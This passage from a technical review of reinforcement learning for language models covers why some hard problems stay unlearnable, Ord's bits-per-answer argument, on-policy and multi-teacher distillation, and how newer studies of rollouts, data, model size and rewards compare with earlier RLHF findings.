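They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table gives the percentage of hard problems in each group. The runs disagreed on the remaining problems.

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 |
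| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 |

About half of the hard problems for which the policy consistently found correct solutions were unlearnable. To test whether correct rollouts for these problems were too rare, the team made sure that every group of eight contained exactly one, reusing earlier ones when necessary. The policy improved more slowly than before on the learnable problems and still did not improve on the others. The gap between the two sets of problems also remained when the team used 64 rollouts per problem and when it fine-tuned the policy on correct solutions from another model.

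Raising the clipping limit and removing the KL penalty also made no difference on the unlearnable problems. Correct solutions to these problems were no less probable under the initial policy than correct solutions to other problems, and clipping affected both about equally.

Chen, He and Zhao then sampled 1,000 responses per problem, kept the correct ones, and computed their average gradient, which is the direction in which the problem pushes the model's parameters. Easy problems produced similar gradients, so learning one of them helps with the others. The unlearnable problems had gradients unlike those of any other problem, including one another. The model's reasoning on them was also often incoherent or wrong even when the final answer was right, so rewarding those responses would reinforce lucky answers more than a method for solving the problem.

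This seems to conflict with CoScale-RL, in which a few dozen solutions made an AIME problem learnable, but the experiments differ. CoScale-RL's demonstration used a single problem, 50 solutions, 512 rollouts per step, and a model three times as large as the smallest one here. Its full method also drops problems after repeated failures.

Whether a problem counts as "unlearnable" also depends on when training stops. With longer training, the reward on some of these problems suddenly rose, as in the abrupt jumps that other work describes. Accuracy on held-out problems fell at the same time, which suggests that the policy was memorising the training problems.

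Varying the training data and starting with easier problems did little to make the gradients more alike. Extensive *mid-training*, which is further next-token training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, had a much larger effect. Extra pretraining on mathematics had similarly helped the Llama model that Rahman and colleagues studied.

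## The view that one reward per answer carries too little information

A reward for a correct answer can reinforce incoherent reasoning, because one number at the end of a long response does not show which tokens mattered. Toby Ord argues more broadly in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a pass-or-fail reward gives the policy at most one bit of information after it generates thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining offers information at every token.

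### Counting the bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Vocabularies contain 50,000 or 100,000 tokens, so identifying one token takes about 16 bits. By late pretraining the model can predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits of new information. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, which can store about 30 trillion bits, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. This also gives 3 bits per token.

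So 10,000 tokens of pretraining text offer about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token answer to a maths problem offers at most one. The reward carries less than a bit when its outcome is easy to predict. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a 10,000-token answer, the formula gives:

| Success rate | Bits per answer | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage per token |
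|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 times |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.0000081 | 370,000 times |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 2.6 million times |

At a success rate of 1%, a correct answer carries 6.6 bits, but the policy has to generate a hundred answers on average, or a million tokens, to find one. The formula gives the same values for success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% as for 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so the information per answer also shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%. Longer tasks reduce the information per token further. Ord guesses that the hardest tasks for agents in 2025 took about a million output tokens, which would mean at most one bit per million tokens.

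### Few bits can still be valuable

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas it is nearly always useful to know whether a solution works.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose by more than 60 points, even though the checks on its roughly 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most one bit each, or less than 0.7 megabytes in total. Picking the best of a thousand strategies takes only ten bits, so this gain makes sense if the base model already had most of the necessary skills and training only had to select among them, as in the model that Cheng and colleagues propose.

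The argument also explains slow learning better than it explains a plateau. With little information per answer, progress should be slow, but it should continue as long as the policy has prompts that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The argument also fits RLHF poorly. A reward model's score can take many values, so it may carry more than one bit, yet RLHF levelled off in the 2024 experiments, while R1-Zero improved much further with pass-or-fail checks.

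Finer scores are one possible remedy. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Another possible remedy is process supervision, which Hou and colleagues tried for choosing among responses but not for training policies.

Ord hypothesizes that, because of this shortage of information, reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers train them on but produces fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. His separate estimate of how performance scales with training compute, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, rests on benchmark data. A result from the Chinese developer Xiaomi is some evidence against Ord's hypothesis. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on about 120,000 programming environments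 also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. But developers routinely measure all of these abilities, and Ord is mainly concerned about abilities they don't measure.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation scores every token. It requires a second language model, the *teacher*, that is already good at the task. The policy being trained is the *student*.

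The student first writes a response to a prompt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads the response and computes the probability that it would have given each token, in the context of the prompt and the student's earlier tokens. Since the teacher writes nothing, this takes a single pass through the network. The score for token $y_t$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

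$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The update uses this score as the token's advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. For a token to which the student gave 0.1 and the teacher 0.8, the advantage is +2.1.

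The scores, summed over a response and averaged over the student's own responses, equal minus the *reverse KL divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$, so training minimises this divergence. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same form. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out that a developer whose software already has such a penalty can switch to distillation by changing one line to replace the reference model with the teacher. In the lab's version, each token's score affects only that token. Accounting for a token's effect on later tokens would be more mathematically correct, but the lab found that it did not help.

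Minimising reverse KL divergence discourages behaviour the teacher would avoid but allows the student to lose some of the teacher's variety. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student always uses one of them. The reverse KL divergence is only 0.69, because the teacher also uses the student's method. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's responses, is infinite, because the student never uses the other method.

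Fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote also provides information at every token, but only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, nothing in its training shows it how to recover, and the errors can compound over a long response. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own mistakes, but with only one reward per response. Thinking Machines Lab compares imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your moves.

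In one of the lab's examples, a small model had to work out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. A check on the answer would have penalised every token equally.

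### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The student matched the teacher's final AIME score in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, and the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

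This comparison leaves out the compute used for the entire reinforcement learning run that produced the teacher. The experiment therefore measures how much compute a second model needs to learn what the first one learned.

On-policy distillation saves compute when a teacher model already exists. Alibaba's Qwen team started from an 8B model that had learned from teacher text and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. When Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this result, its model went from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% through further imitation of teacher text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the text already existed. That estimate assumes a trend observed up to 400,000 prompts would have continued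 to 2 million.

The lab also distilled its maths teacher using a single problem, a limit from calculus. After 5,120 responses to that problem, the student nearly matched the teacher on AIME. As with the small models that Rahman and colleagues trained on eight problems, most of the gain probably came from abilities the student already had.

### Many teachers, one student

Developers of large models use on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills. Training one policy on mathematics, programming, web search and conversation together can make the tasks interfere, and training on them in sequence can make the policy forget earlier ones. In *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, often from the same fine-tuned model. A copy of that model then becomes the student. It writes responses to prompts from every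 domain, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores the tokens in the response.

Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309B parameters. By default, it adds an ordinary reward for the outcome to the teacher's score:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{T}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher for the prompt's domain, $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is an advantage of the kind GRPO computes, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

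DeepSeek went further by replacing the stage in which its earlier models had learned several domains together through reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialists, each trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO, taught a single student instead. DeepSeek compared the student and teacher on every token in the vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the sampled tokens was noisy and often made training unstable.

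NVIDIA kept the joint reinforcement learning stage, but each domain supplied only a small part of every batch, and balancing the domains became harder as their number grew (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The team therefore trained more than ten specialists and distilled them into the jointly trained model. It then trained some new specialists from the result and distilled again. Comparing whole distributions during distillation had no benefit over scoring sampled tokens, and it did worse on some agent tasks.

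The table gives percentage scores for the two models whose developers published results for both teachers and students. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs, BrowseComp of hard web searches, Terminal Bench of command-line tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) of expert-level questions.

| Model | Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
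| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | HLE | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The students came close to their teachers in mathematics and programming, and sometimes surpassed them, but did so much less consistently on web search and HLE.

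None of these results shows that distillation is better than joint reinforcement learning. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the two using Qwen3-30B-A3B in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, distillation scored 0.94, joint reinforcement learning 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' responses 0.82, and training on the domains one after another 0.78. Merging the specialists' parameters scored between 0.33 and 0.86, depending on the formula.

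Distillation's lead over joint training is small. The largest part comes from SWE-Bench Verified, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of the tasks and the jointly trained model 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks in a single evaluation. Distillation needed far fewer samples, about 30,000 in software engineering compared with at least 150,000 for joint training. But training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 rollouts, so the whole process used about as much reinforcement learning as joint training, plus the distillation.

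The practical advantages may matter more to a large developer. Separate teams can train specialists in parallel with different algorithms, and a failed run affects only one domain. By July 2026, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* described merging twelve specialists into a 250B-parameter model with KL divergence as the only objective.

The method still needs careful monitoring. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, during the training of a later model, some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined.

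### The model as its own teacher

The teacher can be an earlier version of the same model. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with company documents, fine-tuning on the documents taught Qwen3-8B new facts but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. When the lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the score recovered to 83% and the model kept its new knowledge.

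*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the current model as the teacher. The teacher receives each prompt together with an expert's response to it, while the student receives only the prompt. The student writes its own response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Two other groups independently proposed self-distillation at about the same time.

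The method has a close connection to reinforcement learning. POLAR's starting point was that a reward function is equivalent to the difference between an ideal policy and the current one. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration behaves like the ideal policy, which gives the reward

$$r(x,y,c) = \log\pi(y\mid x,c) - \log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A response earns a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. No check or reward model is necessary. (The derivation leads to reverse KL, but the team got its best results with forward KL.)

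They tested the assumption on a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose the right software tool. It succeeded on 42% of requests without a demonstration and on all of them with one. The demonstration contains a correct answer, but the team read 50 of the teacher's responses and found sound reasoning in every one, so it was not just copying. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26, which probably helps limit forgetting. When one model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning lost much of them.

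Self-distillation can therefore teach a model without reinforcement learning, but it needs a source of demonstrations and a model that can use them. If the model can't follow a demonstration, its scores as a teacher will be no better than its answers as a student.

### What limits the student

Thinking Machines Lab regards reinforcement learning as a search for better strategies, in which most of the compute goes into trying them out. Distillation skips the search and teaches only the strategy that the teacher ended up with. The many bits in the teacher's scores therefore describe behaviour that, in the large-model pipelines, the teachers learned largely through ordinary rewards. Distillation passes those gains on with less compute, but they still have to be found first. DeepSeek, for example, replaced joint reinforcement learning with distillation, but moved the search into the training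 of the specialists.

If the KL divergence is the only objective, the best a student can do on it is to match its teacher exactly. The student can still exceed a teacher on a test, because errors in copying may help and because several teachers may contribute. NVIDIA thinks its model beat the Terminal Bench specialist partly because it had learned data-science skills from the teacher for office work. An outcome reward like Xiaomi's removes the formal limit, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes in its account of MiMo-V2.5, a later model. But any improvement beyond the teachers then has to come from reinforcement learning.

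The student's own samples impose a tighter limit. The teacher can only score what the student writes, so a strategy that the student almost never tries gets almost no reinforcement. This probably explains the weak results on HLE, where distillation recovered only 17% of the lead that NVIDIA's reasoning specialist had over the student. The specialist had gained part of its ability from fine-tuning on text written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Web search fits the same pattern, since Xiaomi's and NVIDIA's BrowseComp teachers had both learned from demonstrations. NVIDIA's student closed only a tenth of the gap without extra preparation, but two thirds when it was briefly fine-tuned on the teacher's data before distillation. On HLE, the same preparation added only 0.4 points.

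A stronger model can be a worse teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its starting score. Comparing the models on the 64 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability, instead of just the sampled token, reduced the score to less than 1%. At the start of training, the KL divergence per token was nearly five times as high as with the specialist. The student's responses were unlike anything the larger model would have written, so the scores the larger model gave them were mostly penalties. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the two models need compatible ways of thinking. It adds that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already gained in training, which a higher test score does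 not guarantee.

A student can also nearly match its teacher on familiar tasks without generalising as well. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) experimented with a tiny model, using reinforcement learning to train a teacher on arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations. The student acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

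Qwen3-8B students trained on narrow sets of maths problems reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests but fell 8.6 points below the original model on the harder ones. The teachers had fallen by 11.4 points, so distillation passed on most, but not all, of the damage from reinforcement learning. This result is partly built into the design, because the researchers classed a test as outside the training range if at least one teacher had clearly got worse on it. In a better check, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was generally stronger than the student on the hard tests too, yet the student still lost 3 points on them. The loss disappeared when the researchers combined a capable teacher with broader training data.

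A developer can raise the limit by repeating the cycle. Ma and colleagues started with the student they had already distilled and used reinforcement learning to train new specialists from it in mathematics and instruction following. On their scale, the new specialists scored 1.03, up from 0.94 and slightly above the first set of teachers. A second round of distillation brought the student to 0.99.

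## How the alternatives compare with RLHF

Hou and colleagues found that RLHF improved little with extra rollouts, prompts or training time, improved somewhat with a larger reward model, and helped larger policies less. Other researchers have since tested the same five factors, mostly with rewards based on checking answers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) varied model size, data and compute in mathematics. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts between prompts, attempts per prompt and updates. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) kept total compute roughly constant and varied what it was used for, including the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small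 policy with several kinds of reward.

Much of the apparent disagreement with the RLHF study comes from differences in experimental setup, but the results on policy size conflict more directly.

| Factor | RLHF, according to Hou and colleagues | Newer result | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt | Little gain beyond 4 to 8 | The best number rises with compute, up to 512 on easy problems (Cheng, Xie and colleagues) | Hardly: the RLHF runs stopped at 16 and kept the number of updates fixed |
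| Training data | More prompts barely raised test scores | Repeating problems up to 25 times works about as well as using new ones (Tan and colleagues) | No: the newer test varies repetition, not the total amount of training |
| Length of training | Most improvement came early | Pass rates rise for much longer, then also level off (Khatri and colleagues) | On when training saturates, but not on whether it does |
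| Policy size | Gains shrank from 9B to 200B parameters | Larger models learn more efficiently, up to 72B (Tan and colleagues) | Yes |
| Reward quality | A larger reward model helped reasoning modestly | Complex answers need a strong model as the checker (Aggarwal and colleagues) | No: the newer checker sees the correct answer |

### Rollouts per prompt

Cheng, Xie and colleagues measure compute by the total number of rollouts,

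$$C = B\,n\,M$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts in each batch, $n$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 prompts per batch, for example, a budget of 3.2 million rollouts pays for 6,250 updates if each prompt gets 16 rollouts, but only 195 if each gets 512. Larger groups make each update more accurate but leave room for fewer updates.

The team used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, mainly to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. They prepared an easy set of 6,000 maths problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set of 5,000, which it solved in at most one of 16 attempts. For each group size, they fitted an S-shaped curve of validation score against compute, then found which group size scored highest at each compute budget.

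Small groups improved the policy quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups kept improving it for longer, so the best group size rose with the budget. On easy problems with 32 prompts per batch, the best size rose to 512, and the team found no benefit from larger groups of up to 2,048. On hard problems, the best size stopped rising sooner, and groups of 512 led to lower final scores.

Larger groups increased the share of hard problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts. If the policy solves a problem 3% of the time, a group of eight rollouts includes a correct one only 22% of the time, while a group of 128 includes one 98% of the time. But even large groups provide little signal on problems that the policy almost never solves. Beyond a certain group size, the average score rose more when the team used the compute for further updates, which improved the policy on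 problems it could already sometimes solve. On easy problems, large groups mainly helped the policy solve the same problem every time.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger groups over more updates to interference between problems. In theory, more updates would work better if the policy learned each problem separately. Even in the easy set, by the end of training the policy was almost unable to solve some problems it had often solved before. For the same compute, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly across problems than groups of 8.

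The number of prompts per batch mattered less than the group size. On the easy set, the validation score varied by 9.2% across group sizes and by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the hard set, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%. The team recommends using the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable. Larger groups also helped at high budgets with PPO and CISPO, and with two other base models, although the best size varied.

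These results do not directly contradict the RLHF finding. Hou and colleagues tried at most 16 responses per prompt and kept the number of updates the same, so they never tested large groups in long runs. Their learning rate may also have contributed to the saturation. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got better results by raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size than by leaving it unchanged. Under that rule, a batch 16 times as large gets a learning rate four times as high. The RLHF paper describes a constant learning rate. If that means the same rate for every batch size, the larger batches made the policy updates more accurate but not larger.

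It is still unclear whether groups of 512 responses per prompt would help with a learned reward. They would make the gradient less noisy, but would not correct a reward model that scores the wrong responses higher. In the RLHF study, open-ended chat scores had already fallen at 16 responses per prompt.

### Training data and length of training

Hou and colleagues added updates whenever they added prompts, so their experiment can't separate the value of new problems from the value of longer training. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples in one experiment and drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Their full set had more than 50,000 maths problems. They trained with GRPO, rewarded only correct answers, and tested the policies on 500 held-out problems. Using each training problem up to 25 times didn't significantly reduce performance,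 but using each one 100 times caused the policy to overfit.

A small problem set limits how much compute a developer can use well. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size peaked at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

The choice of problems can matter more than their number. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 100 to 500 generated problems in counting, graph theory and spatial reasoning. Mixing easy, medium and hard problems made training up to five times as sample-efficient as using easy ones alone. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the harder problems also differed in other ways, such as the type of operation.

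These studies support the RLHF finding that new prompts alone are not enough to keep performance rising, but they give more reason to expect gains from further updates. In Tan's experiments, the error rate fell steadily with each multiplication of the training data, and early results predicted later ones well. But that pattern describes the period of rapid improvement. An appendix to the same paper fits an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and the much longer runs of Khatri and colleagues also follow such a curve.

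The choice of test also favours the newer studies. Tan's and Khatri's main curves measure performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, while Hou and colleagues used public benchmarks, where scores can stop rising sooner.

### Do larger policies gain more or less?

In the RLHF study, the gain more than halved as the policy grew from 9B to 200B parameters. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made better use of both compute and data. They summarise their results on compute with the formula

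$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

where $L$ is the share of held-out problems that the policy gets wrong, $C$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E(N)$ sets the height of the curve. The slope $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency. It grows with model size but never exceeds $K_{\max}$.

For the Qwen2.5 base models, one fit gave $K_{\max}=0.135$ and $N_0=13.1$ billion. At these values, ten times as much compute removes about 10% of a 7B model's errors, 20% of a 32B model's and 23% of a 72B model's. Even for an infinitely large model, it would remove only 27%. A fit to the models with up to 32B parameters closely predicted the 72B model's slope. At low compute budgets, however, the 32B model outperformed the 72B model because each of its updates took less compute.

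The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1B to 70B parameters, but their efficiency limit was lower. The largest solved about 50% of the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. Size also helped outside mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The larger ones learned faster and levelled off higher under all four reward designs.

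#### Different metrics

The studies conflict partly because they define a gain differently. Hou and colleagues counted percentage points, while $k(N)$ measures the proportion of errors that training removes. A five-point gain removes about 6% of the errors if it lowers the error rate from 90% to 85%, but 10% if it lowers the rate from 50% to 45%. The same gain in points therefore produces a higher $k(N)$ for models that already make fewer errors.

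But the conflict remains when both gains are measured in points. In the appendix with the S-shaped curve, Tan and colleagues estimate the total improvement that reinforcement learning can bring to each base model. It is about 7 points for the 3B model, 19 for 7B, 25 for 14B, 33 for 32B and 31 for 72B. These estimates are extrapolated from the first 30% of each run, but they rise steeply between 7B and 32B, whereas the gains from RLHF were shrinking from 9B upwards. The estimates level off after 32B, and Tan and colleagues tested nothing above 72B, so gains from checked rewards could also shrink in much larger models.

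Tan's team used the same learning rate and batch size for every model, so fixed settings alone do not make gains shrink with size. Hou's fixed settings may still have been a poor fit for the 200B policy.

#### Headroom

Tan's smallest models gained the least even though they started with the highest error rates, so the number of errors left to correct is not the main factor. Most of the problems were probably too hard for these models to learn from. The gain depends on how many problems a model can learn to solve reliably. That number grows with the model's ability at first, but must shrink once the model can already solve nearly all of them.

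*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares two models with similar headroom, the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 base models. Averaged over six benchmarks, their pass@1 was 37.9% and 37.7%. RLVR raised it by 13.1 points to 51.0% for the 7B model and by 16.9 points to 54.6% for the 14B model. Pass@64 was around 75% to 77% for both models before and after training, so the base models could already solve many problems in 64 attempts that they usually failed in one. RLVR closed 35% of the initial gap between pass@1 and pass@64 for the 7B model and 43% for the 14B model.

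This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that size does not reduce the gain from checked rewards when the starting scores are equal. Part of the RLHF result could still be due to the 200B policy having less room to improve, because it probably started well ahead of the 9B one on the same tests.

#### A reward model weaker than the policy

A 32B reward model may not be able to distinguish a 200B policy's good answers from its subtly wrong ones. A check against a known answer does not have this problem, which would explain why larger policies do well with RLVR but not with RLHF.

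Some of the evidence supports this. Aggarwal and colleagues tested many pairs of policies and judges and concluded that the judge has to be substantially more capable than the policy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer, a noisy substitute for correctness, and found that smaller models stayed stable for longer. In one family, the 3B model stayed stable for about 40 steps longer than the 8B model.

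Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on creative writing against a fixed 4B judge. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies scored higher across the whole range of sizes. These scores measure the level each policy reached, not how much it improved, so larger policies could still have gained less from training.

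Other results fit this explanation less well. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one did, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same with rubrics. Hou and colleagues also saw gains shrink when the reward model had 200B parameters. But that reward model was only as large as the largest policy, so it may have lacked the advantage in ability that Aggarwal's team considers essential.

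The comparison between 7B and 32B models shows that different metrics cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, and headroom alone cannot account for Tan's results. Errors in the learned reward are the most plausible remaining cause, although the evidence for them is indirect. The studies also used different model families, and Hou and colleagues had applied supervised fine-tuning to their models. The fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Tan's instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern as the base models.

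### How much a better reward helps

Larger reward models still bring moderate gains in newer work. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that replacing a 7B reward model with a 72B one raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by about 3%, while programming scores changed by less than 1%. Hou and colleagues found similar results for reasoning. The power laws that Dou and colleagues fitted describe only the reward models, so they don't show how much policies benefit.

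Replacing the reward model with a program does not always help either. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three ways of comparing its answers with a reference. The first, Math-Verify, is a program that applies fixed rules to decide whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The other two were a small language model trained to compare answers and GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI.

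When the training problems had simple numerical answers, the policy's average score over eight tests rose from 13.3% to between 28.7% and 30.5%, whichever checker the team used. When the answers were matrices, sets or piecewise functions, the score depended heavily on the checker. It rose to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B but only to 16.3% with Math-Verify, which often failed to recognise that two complicated expressions were equivalent. With the small language model as the checker, the score fell to 9.5%.

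This fall would have been hard to predict from an ordinary accuracy test. On 168 difficult cases, the small model agreed with human judges 83% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 95%, and Math-Verify only 6%. The last figure greatly understates Math-Verify's usual accuracy, because the team chose cases where it disagreed with another strong model. The policy still did better with Math-Verify than with the small model. This may be because accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones, but the paper does not establish that explanation.

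*CompassVerifier* (2025) also reports that training with a learned checker produced better policies than training with Math-Verify. But in both studies, the learned checker is given the reference answer and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. The reward model in the RLHF study had to judge correctness without a reference answer. The newer results therefore show that accurate checking helps, but not that a larger preference model would raise the plateau of RLHF.

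### Learned and checked rewards at equal compute

A large reward model uses compute that could have paid for more rollouts or updates. Wilhelm and Kao include this cost by dividing the total into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}$$

Training compute is divided among search (generating rollouts), learning (updating the policy) and running the reward model. The experiments used GRPO with two rollouts per prompt to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on maths problems. To save compute, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices while the original parameters stay frozen. They varied the size of these matrices and the number of updates so that runs with similar total compute used different shares of it for learning.

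A larger policy gets fewer updates from the same amount of compute. In the main experiment, the longest runs gave the 1.5B model 140 updates and the 7B model 30. Wilhelm and Kao found no division of compute that was best for every model size, reward and test.

The comparison with the 3B policy covered five rewards, including a plain check on the final answer and a 7B process reward model, which scored the steps of the solution. With the rule-based rewards, the run that scored best on its own training reward used about 72% of its compute for learning. With the process reward model, this share was about 44%.

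Almost all of that difference comes from how they count compute. For each generated token, their formula counts the policy's 3 billion parameters and, where there is a reward model, the reward model's 7 billion as well. Adding the reward model therefore multiplies the compute for everything except learning by 3.3. If nothing else about the run changes, learning's share of the compute falls from 72% to 44%. With the same total compute, a developer using the process reward model can therefore make about 40% fewer updates.

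The best policy trained with the process reward model averaged 71.4% on GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained with the plain check. Each figure comes from 500 problems, so the gap is about three problems and could easily be due to chance. The experiment also put the check at a disadvantage by using only two rollouts per prompt. With two rollouts, a pass-or-fail reward provides a signal only when one is right and the other wrong, which happens at most half the time on average for a given problem, while a process reward model can also give different scores to two wrong answers.

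Wilhelm and Kao also propose a method for choosing how to divide the compute, based on a few pilot runs. It correctly identified whether a setting needed more or less learning, but the runs it recommended did not beat the best one they already had. In a separate test on the pilot data, predicting the average reward gave a smaller error than any formula based on the division of compute. Their accounting is therefore more convincing than any advice about how to divide the compute.

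This is the closest published comparison of learned and checked rewards at equal compute, but its learned reward scores mathematical steps rather than predicting human preferences. No published experiment appears to compare an ordinary RLHF reward model with a checked reward at equal compute.

Aggarwal and colleagues come closer to RLHF proper but do not equalise compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with an 8B preference model, with Math-Verify, and with a 32B judge that reasons before scoring. The judge produced the best policy in both mathematics and instruction following, especially when the answers to the training problems were hard to check. But it was also four times as large as the preference model, wrote an explanation for each score, and had been trained on the policy's own responses, with labels from GPT-OSS-120B. The result shows what a strong judge can achieve, but not which reward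 improves the policy most for a given amount of compute.

### Preference and correctness are different goals

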